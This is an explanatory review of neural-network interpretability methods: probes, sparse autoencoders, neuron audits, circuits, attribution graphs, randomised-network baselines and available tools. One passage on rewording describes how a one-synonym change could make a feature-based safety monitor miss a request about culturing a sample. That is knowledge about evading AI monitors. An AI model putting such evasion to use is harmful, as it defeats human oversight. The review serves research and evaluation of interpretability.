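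In the XOR network, a probe on the two hidden activations can detect perfectly when both inputs are on, because the second activation is active only in that case. But no probe can always determine whether x₁ is on, because the activations are the same (1 and 0) when only x₁ is on as when only x₂ is. The hidden layer has discarded the difference between those two cases, so the last step can't be using it.

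Suppose the network has a third hidden neuron, ReLU(x₁), with an outgoing weight of zero. A probe can read x₁ perfectly from this neuron, yet the neuron has no effect on the output. A probe therefore shows what can be read from the activations, which may include much that the network never uses. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers placed in the hidden layers. To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see whether the output changes.

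### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that somebody has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder produces its own list. It is a second network, with one hidden layer, that learns to reproduce the first network's activations, and it usually has many more hidden neurons than the layer it imitates has activations. For a vector of activations v, it calculates

fᵢ = ReLU(cᵢ + eᵢ · v), for each entry i on the list

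v̂ = m + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

Here v̂ is the reconstruction, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ is how strongly the corresponding internal feature is present. The dot stands for a dot product. Training adjusts the c's, e's, d's and m to minimise the average of

|v − v̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the f's at zero, and λ sets its weight. The penalty favors describing a text with a short list of directions. Without it, the autoencoder could copy the activations in countless ways that would be no easier to read than the original. The length of each direction d must be fixed because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every f and stretching every d to match.

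The penalty also affects which entries end up on the list. The French legal text above has the vector (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with entries for French, law and date can describe it exactly as one unit of French plus one of law, for a penalty of 2λ. But the vector has length 1, so an autoencoder with a fourth entry for "French legal text" can use that entry alone, for a penalty of λ. If such texts are common, training favours the fourth entry, even if the original network never treats French law as a topic of its own. The penalty also makes the f's slightly too small. For a text that is only French, the best f is 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. Many newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the largest few f's. Barez and colleagues list other faults, such as entries that never become active, duplicates, and entries that differ between training runs.

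As with neurons, somebody still has to name each entry by looking at the texts that activate it, although a language model can do much of this work. The entries are often easier to name than neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, applied a sparse autoencoder to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. A rater scored how well explanations fitted the neurons and the entries on a 14-point scale. The median score was 12 for entries and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis.

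*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton and colleagues, did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average word piece. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so the feature affected the output. The autoencoders' reconstructions left out up to 35% of the variation in the activations.

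Sparse autoencoders did worse when researchers compared them with simple probes on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, used 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The researchers fitted some probes to the raw activations and others to a small selection of autoencoder entries. They also made the tasks harder by using few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data, because a list of meaningful features might help in those cases. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets. But when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset without looking at the test results, adding autoencoder probes to the choices did not consistently improve results.

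Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported something similar in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts it hadn't seen. A single autoencoder entry couldn't fit even the training data well. A probe on about 20 entries could, but did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompts. A probe on the reconstructed activations also did worse, so the autoencoder seems to have lost some relevant information. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result.

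Both studies tested properties that people had already labelled, which strongly favours probes. Autoencoders may still be useful for discovering a property that nobody was looking for, such as the bridge feature. But a bank or laboratory that knows what it wants to detect has little reason to train an autoencoder first.

### The argument that neurons are legible after all

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had described the neuron for cats and cars, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had turned away from neurons by mistake. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, based on months of studying neurons in image and language models at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

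According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. *Zoom In* had also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as superposition would predict. Cammarata says that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

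People could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In that version, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had a neuron for each kind. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smaller networks should have combined unrelated things in single neurons instead.

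Cammarata proposes that most of a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses develop from earlier ones during training, and calls this process recursive generalization. A neuron in a language model might first respond to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

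The essay's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model:

| What the audits found | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

The percentages are of poles, not neurons. In this model, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign counts as a pole. A neuron with one job at each pole therefore counts as two successes, even if the two jobs differ.

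The percentages also depend on what counts as one job and how strong an activation has to be to count. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to stories about other voyages and old technologies such as steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs, until the researchers noticed that it often becomes active when the next word is "boat". Cammarata warns against treating the score as precise. The essay also can't rule out that some links are invented, because a resourceful reader can connect almost any two things. A description has better support if it predicts what a neuron will do on new texts.

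*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, reports such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model. Like Kimi K3, it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some blocks of its weights for each word piece. An AI agent ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Given only this description, another model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching it off. They could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word pieces.

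These results are much better than those of earlier attempts. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 project at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. But random text is an easy comparison. Few random passages mention Colorado, so even a description as vague as "places in the American West" would probably distinguish a Colorado neuron's texts from random ones. The test of substituted activations is harder, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

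In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic reached similar conclusions by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what activates it. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that becomes active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

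In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Like the studies of sparse autoencoders, this result suggests that a fitted classifier is hard to beat with ready-made parts when labels are available.

### Replies to Cammarata

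The first reactions from specialists were mixed, and *Media Monitor* lists three sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

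Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't show how the neurons combine, and a language model has a great many of them.

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many. Tigges and colleagues had found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the blocks the model selected, and its loss (its error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 open models and recorded how many neurons each needed per word piece. Among the ordinary models, which use all their weights every time, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total:

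| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per word piece |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a person spending ten seconds on each would take more than a month to go through those that the largest Gemma model needs for a single word piece. Lipton found the same problem with very large linear models. inneratom-ai also points out that the 92.2% figure leaves out a block of neurons that is always on in the model Goodfire tested. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, instead of about 8%. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main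 function.

Superposition may also occur in the residual stream, a running vector that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition there but not in the neurons, because the residual stream has more need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and the picture of three arrows on a page could still apply to the residual stream.

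All the published audits cover models whose weights anyone can download. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a generally friendly reply, notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques would work on those companies' unpublished designs, but says at least some probably would.

### A complete circuit for modular addition

A circuit is a set of parts that together carry out a task. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) describes the best-understood example, found in a small network that adds numbers as a clock does. On a 12-hour clock, seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. The network's count started again at 113. It had one attention layer and 512 neurons, and the researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

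The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is a turn of 30°.

1. Look up the cosine and sine of each number's angle. For 8 o'clock, the angle A is 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87. For 7 hours, the angle B is 210°, with a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5.

2. Multiply these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

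cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

3. Score each possible answer, with angle C, by how well it matches:

score = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

With the values from step 2, the score is sin C. It is 1 for 3 o'clock (90°), 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock, and −1 for 9 o'clock, so the right answer, 3 o'clock, gets the highest score.

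The first step is a table of vectors, one per number, which the network learned during training. The third is a weighted sum, as in a logistic regression with 12 possible answers. Only the second step needs more than a table or a weighted sum, because it has to multiply inputs together, which weighted sums can't do. A person had to add the product x₁x₂ to the XOR formula by hand, whereas this network approximates its products with attention and ReLU neurons.

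On a single clock with 113 hours, the right answer would score 1 and the one next to it 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore uses five clocks whose hands move at different speeds, advancing 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places out of 113 for each extra hour. It adds up their scores. If the clocks had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2. Networks the researchers trained from other random starting weights used the same method with different speeds.

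Nanda and colleagues found the clocks by breaking the learned table of vectors into waves of different frequencies. A few frequencies made up almost all of the table. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores across all 12,769 pairs. About 85% of the network's neurons each closely followed a formula involving just one of the five frequencies.

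Knowing the circuit also helped explain a sudden, puzzling improvement during training. The network memorised its training pairs early on but got almost all other pairs wrong until much later, when it began to answer them correctly. The researchers measured the five frequencies and saw the circuit forming gradually, long before this improvement.

The formula offers nearly what a coefficient table does, because it is short and covers every possible input. But the network did only one task, and the researchers knew the correct rule and could list all the inputs. They also had to recognise a formula from trigonometry in the weights. Hardly anyone could write down in advance a rule for what a language model does with a paragraph.

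### An attribution graph from a large model

Anthropic researchers developed a method for explaining a large language model's response to a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first step is to build a replacement model, in which more readable parts imitate some of the original ones.

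They replaced the model's layers of neurons, which alternate with its attention layers. Each replacement is a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder learns to predict a neuron layer's output from that layer's input, using only a few internal features at a time. In the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had 30 million features, a feature can contribute to the outputs of all later layers of neurons. This shortens long chains of features that merely pass the same information along. Sawant and Krejčí illustrate the idea with a sentence about Michael Jordan, in which one feature might represent Jordan, another might represent sport, and a later one might represent a discussion of basketball.

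The replacement model doesn't imitate the original perfectly, so the researchers corrected it separately for each prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention weights and how it rescaled its vectors. Then they used these recorded values in the replacement model and added an error term to make up for what the transcoders got wrong. On that one prompt, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original.

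With those quantities fixed, the only bends left are in the features themselves, and the input to each feature is a plain sum:

input to feature j = constant + sum of (activation of feature i × connection from i to j) + contributions from word pieces and errors

Each term is an activation times a coefficient, like the 2.5 for age or the 0.7 for smoking in the illness model. In an attribution graph, the features are points and these terms are arrows. In effect, the graph contains a small table of contributions for every active feature. The full graph is too large to read, so software removes the points that affect the output least, and a person groups features with similar meanings.

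One of the prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly continued with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both activate features that favour saying "Austin". A weaker route runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to combine two-step reasoning with an association between the two cities. When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

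No coefficient or attribution for the word "Dallas" would have shown the Texas step, because "Texas" doesn't appear in the prompt. But the graph covers far less than the clock formula does. It applies to one prompt, and its coefficients change when the attention changes, so each new prompt needs its own graph. It also takes the attention as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to some words and not others. Its error terms are parts of the calculation that nobody has explained.

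The replacement is much less reliable without its corrections. In *Circuit Tracing*, the best uncorrected replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next word piece as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

A circuit made of the model's own neurons doesn't require a transcoder. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that such circuits can be small and faithful. Tigges and colleagues also trace which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output. If Cammarata is right about the neurons, using them directly would avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces, but someone would still have to read the graph. Anthropic said each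 of its own graphs took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only a few dozen words.

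## How can an explanation of a network be checked?

The smoking coefficient of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.2 and can be tested against the null hypothesis that the true coefficient is zero. An attribution graph has no standard error or null hypothesis. Researchers can test parts of it by intervening, as they did with the Texas features. But to judge how surprising a finding is, they also need to know what results their method produces when there is nothing to find.

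### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested each spot separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on an untrained copy of BERT, an early language model. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, and found the directions in which these averages varied most. In some layers, a sentence's position along one of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive, with a p-value below 0.05.

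The researchers deliberately made the same mistake as in the salmon study, which was not correcting for the number of tests. If an analyst tests 240 combinations of layer and direction at the 5% significance level and there is nothing to find, about 12 will pass by chance. Multiplying every p-value by 240 would probably remove all of these false positives.

The second result was that a probe fitted to the untrained network's activations predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. This is probably because an untrained network still gives each word piece its own random but fixed vector. The average over a sentence therefore contains some information about its words, and a logistic regression can learn which patterns go with bad reviews. This information really is in the activations, so no correction will remove it, but its presence does not mean the network had learned about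 sentiment.

### Randomised networks as a null hypothesis

The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to run the same method on networks with the same design but random weights. Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps. To turn the comparison into a significance test, the analyst scores the explanation of the trained network, for example by a probe's accuracy, and does the same for B randomised networks:

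p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank. With 20 randomised networks, it would rank first one time in 21, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.048.

The researchers tested probes on BERT by comparing them with probes on 100 randomised networks. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since individual words reveal much of the answer and the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks.

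A third test used a probe to predict places' latitude and longitude from how Pythia-160M, a small open language model, represents their names. The vectors that the model assigns to word pieces before the first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones, and the difference was clear by the last few layers. Someone who probed only those layers would have credited the network's calculations with information that was already in the initial vectors.

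In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a short list of internal features. The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts were ones that activated the feature. In the larger models, descriptions of features from randomised networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

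Even an untrained network can have a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday", and such a feature is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues fed the model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, the scores fell almost to chance. They could also tell trained and randomised networks apart by counting the different word pieces that activated each feature, because features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, while those in randomised networks stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for descriptions is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders find something in trained networks, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing. The same caution applies to the 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report for their descriptions of neurons.

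A badly chosen null hypothesis can make the test too easy. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical quantities inside networks that solve differential equations. When the null was made by shuffling a quantity's values across points in space and time, every quantity passed, because shuffling destroys smoothness and even an untrained network computes smooth functions. The study instead compared each result with results from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and counted it only if it exceeded 95% of them.

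Experiments that change activations also need a suitable comparison. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested a small Qwen model on ten questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the activations they had on other capital questions had almost no effect, because those activations hardly varied from question to question. The 27% drop is therefore not good evidence that these neurons held facts about capitals. Setting them to zero was more like deleting the intercept from a logistic regression, which changes every prediction even though the intercept is the same for every patient.

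### Kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, and all of them can happen with logistic regression as well:

| Failure | In a logistic regression | In an explanation of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A small sample gives an imprecise coefficient | A few of many correlations pass by chance |
| Misspecification | The model assumes a straight line where the effect of age is U-shaped | A LIME explanation predicts no better than a constant |
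| Non-identifiability | An input appears twice, and the data fix only the sum of the two coefficients | Two different circuits reproduce the same answers |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Someone reads an association as a cause | Someone takes a probe's success as proof that the network uses the property |

More data and the usual corrections reduce estimation error. An analyst can detect misspecification by measuring how badly the best available explanation predicts the network. Tests on randomised networks expose many mismatched claims. Non-identifiability is harder to address, because more examples of the same kind can't distinguish between explanations that agree on all of them.

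### Several explanations of one network

The two XOR networks described earlier follow the same rule in different ways. A larger network could contain both:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

log-odds = −1 + 2h₁ − 4h₂ + 2h₃ + 2h₄

The log-odds are 3 when exactly one input is on and −1 otherwise. Neurons h₁ and h₂ still give the right answer for all four input combinations if researchers switch off h₃ and h₄, and h₃ and h₄ do the same if h₁ and h₂ are switched off. A search for the smallest circuit that reproduces the answers could therefore return "at least one input is on, but not both" or "one input is on without the other". Both circuits have two neurons, so researchers can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

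Researchers can show that both explanations are incomplete by forcing a neuron to a value it wouldn't normally take. When both inputs are on, h₃ is 0 and the answer is "no". Setting h₃ to 1 raises the log-odds from −1 to 1 and flips the answer, which couldn't happen if only h₁ and h₂ mattered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the same point for an even simpler network, where two neurons copy one input and either is enough. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

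In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a trained network. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They tested every circuit in it and found 85 that gave perfect answers.

They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off between "low" and "high" activations. For example, h₁ above is 0 with no inputs on, 1 with one and 2 with both, so a cut-off of 0.5 makes it an "or" gate and 1.5 makes it an "and" gate. They found 45,543 interpretations in which all the gates fitted together, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' steps, even under intervention. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network.

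Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates.

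The totals somewhat overstate how much the interpretations differ. In a list of 24 interpretations of one circuit, the first two differ only in how the last neuron would treat a combination of signals that never reaches it. But others differ meaningfully in whether a neuron stands for "not both" or "neither". Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

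Language models are too large for such a count, but Yavuz did one for small groups of neurons. Cammarata's essay on legible neurons includes a riddle about *The Lion King* that Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons doesn't. Yavuz asked three smaller models similar questions and selected 12 neurons for each question, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets. Yavuz gave these neurons the activations they had on a simpler question, such as who the film's main character is.

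For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Sometimes two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Among the questions where the whole group could change the answer, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

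*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same task. This matters less if the circuits do the same thing. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that different circuits were functionally interchangeable, which would make the choice between them harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and got circuits that were not interchangeable. If that is typical, two competent analysts could give a regulator conflicting accounts of the same model.

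### Rewording the input

An explanation may also change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five small open models. They listed the 20 strongest internal features at one word, reworded the text before it, listed the strongest features again and compared the two lists. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists that share 10 of their 20 features score 10/30, or 0.33.

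| Model | Replacement | One synonym | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
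| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

These figures are averages over each model's layers. The GPT-2 autoencoder did worst overall, and its worst layer produced the drops that Ladner and Althoff emphasise, 73% for one synonym and 95% for full rewording.

Ordinary rewording would probably change the lists less than the table suggests. Ladner and Althoff recorded the range of each activation across the reworded sentences, then searched within those ranges for the combination that changed the list most, which need not correspond to any real sentence. In their main example, a request about how someone could culture a sample activates four biological features. The rewording was limited to one synonym, such as "somebody" for "someone", and the search found a combination that activated none of the four. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have missed the request,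 but only if an attacker could find words that produced such activations.

A search can show that the overlap can fall to a certain level, but it can't rule out a lower one. To do that, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier, a program that can prove a network's decision won't change near a given input. The verifier calculates the lowest and highest value each feature could take within the ranges. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest value. For one layer of GPT-2, only two or three of the 20 features met this condition.

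They also calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the autoencoder's output could be from the model's real activations. Retraining the autoencoder to reduce this gap lowered the limit by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder used about 14 features at a time instead of 74, but it reconstructed the original sentences slightly less accurately, and its list of strongest features was not much more stable.

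The instability may come partly from the model itself. GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of the one-word cases. A faithful explanation should change when the model's calculation does, so a perfectly stable list would have been wrong in at least some of these cases. In the illness model, adding a year to someone's age changes one contribution by 0.05 and does not affect the other.

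### How much uniqueness matters

Some of these problems may disappear as methods improve. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in equivalent examples can produce a very different circuit, and offers a method with stability guarantees against such changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers have adopted one at a time, and recommends using them routinely. But if the only evidence is the network's answers, no improvement in estimation will let researchers choose between the two pairs of neurons in the combined XOR network.

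Another reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to correct a network's answer may likewise accept any group of neurons that makes the correction possible. An auditor may need more, because if one circuit that reproduces a bank's decisions uses the applicant's postcode and another doesn't, the auditor can't simply pick one. A claim that a method is useful for a task also needs to be checked against a randomised network, where the method might do just as well.

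Researchers may be able to agree on something broader than a single feature or neuron. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that separately trained autoencoders can find different features that span the same space of directions. Similarly, the sum of the smoking and nicotine coefficients was more reliable than either one, and the clock networks used the same method with different speeds.

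An explanation is easier to test if it predicts something new. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that an explanation should predict when a model will fail and which interventions would change the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite other recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. When several explanations survive testing, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, much as a confidence interval reports a range of values. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses for later testing.

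Researchers can access a network's insides more easily than neuroscientists can access a brain's. They can also run the same input again without the first run having changed the network, and make as many randomised copies as they have the computing power to run, without training any of them.

Researchers still have to work out what the result of an intervention means. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region stopped the birds from singing properly, while birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted regions further along, so it didn't isolate what the silenced region did. Neural networks can also compensate for a missing part. When researchers switch off an attention head, later parts sometimes make up for some of the loss, by an amount that varies from one input to the next.

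## What tools exist for examining a trained network, and what is missing?

Anyone who has a network's weights can switch off an attention head or set a neuron to a chosen value, and free software provides most of the code. Other free tools list internal features, draw attribution graphs or describe activations in English. Since 2025, researchers have begun to test whether these tools help investigators discover anything they would miss by only questioning the model.

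### What an outsider can run

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Models covered | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens, nnsight | A text, and any changes to make inside the model | Activations, and the output after the changes | Open models | Memory to hold the model |
| Gemma Scope | Activations | Active internal features | Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | Little, since Google has done the training |
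| Neuronpedia | A text or search term, typed into a web page | Features with descriptions and example texts | Models for which researchers have contributed features | None |
| Circuit tracing | A prompt | An attribution graph | Mostly small open models | Hours of reading per graph |
| Captum | An input, a baseline and the output to explain | A score for each input | Networks built in PyTorch | From one extra run of the model to thousands |
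| Logit lens, Jacobian lens | A vector of activations | A ranked list of word pieces | Open language models | Very little per reading |
| Trained activation readers | A vector of activations, sometimes with a question | A description or an answer | Open models for which someone has trained a reader | Training a second language model |
| AI investigators | Prompts | An explanation, with experiments | Any model that accepts prompts | A dollar or two per case |

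TransformerLens and nnsight are Python libraries for recording activations and changing them while a model runs. TransformerLens puts many open language models into a common format, so the same code can find the third attention head of layer 10 in any of them. nnsight leaves each model as its developers wrote it, so it works with almost any model built in PyTorch, a popular neural network toolkit.

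Both libraries are free, but the model has to fit in memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes, which fits on one large graphics card. Kimi K3 would need 5,600 gigabytes, or 70 cards with 80 gigabytes each. Researchers can also use nnsight to run experiments on a shared service that hosts some large open models. The recordings are smaller than the models. For a model with 60 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers, saving one vector per layer for each piece of a 1,000-piece text takes 600 megabytes.

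Training a sparse autoencoder takes much more computing power than using one, so most researchers download theirs. Google has released a collection for the Gemma models, and Goodfire has released autoencoders for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Autoencoders and the transcoders used in circuit tracing work only on the model and layer they were trained on, so every new model needs new ones.

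Captum, a library from Meta, calculates most of the attributions for single answers, including integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME. Integrated gradients typically takes dozens of runs of the model, while a good estimate of Shapley values may take thousands. Barez and colleagues have published code notebooks for beginners that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey.

### Putting activations into words

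The logit lens takes a language model's last step, which scores every possible next word piece, and applies it to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer early:

scores = W h

Here h is the earlier layer's vector and W holds the coefficients of the last step. The logit lens works only if the earlier layer represents things the same way as the last one. Suppose the last step reads "Texas" from the first number in a vector and "France" from the second, but a middle layer stores them in the opposite order and later layers swap them. When the middle layer represents Texas, its vector is (0, 1), and the logit lens outputs "France".

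The Jacobian lens corrects for what later layers usually do. It first measures how much each number in the final vector changes when each number in the earlier vector changes slightly, averages these rates over many positions in many texts, and puts them in a matrix J:

scores = W J h

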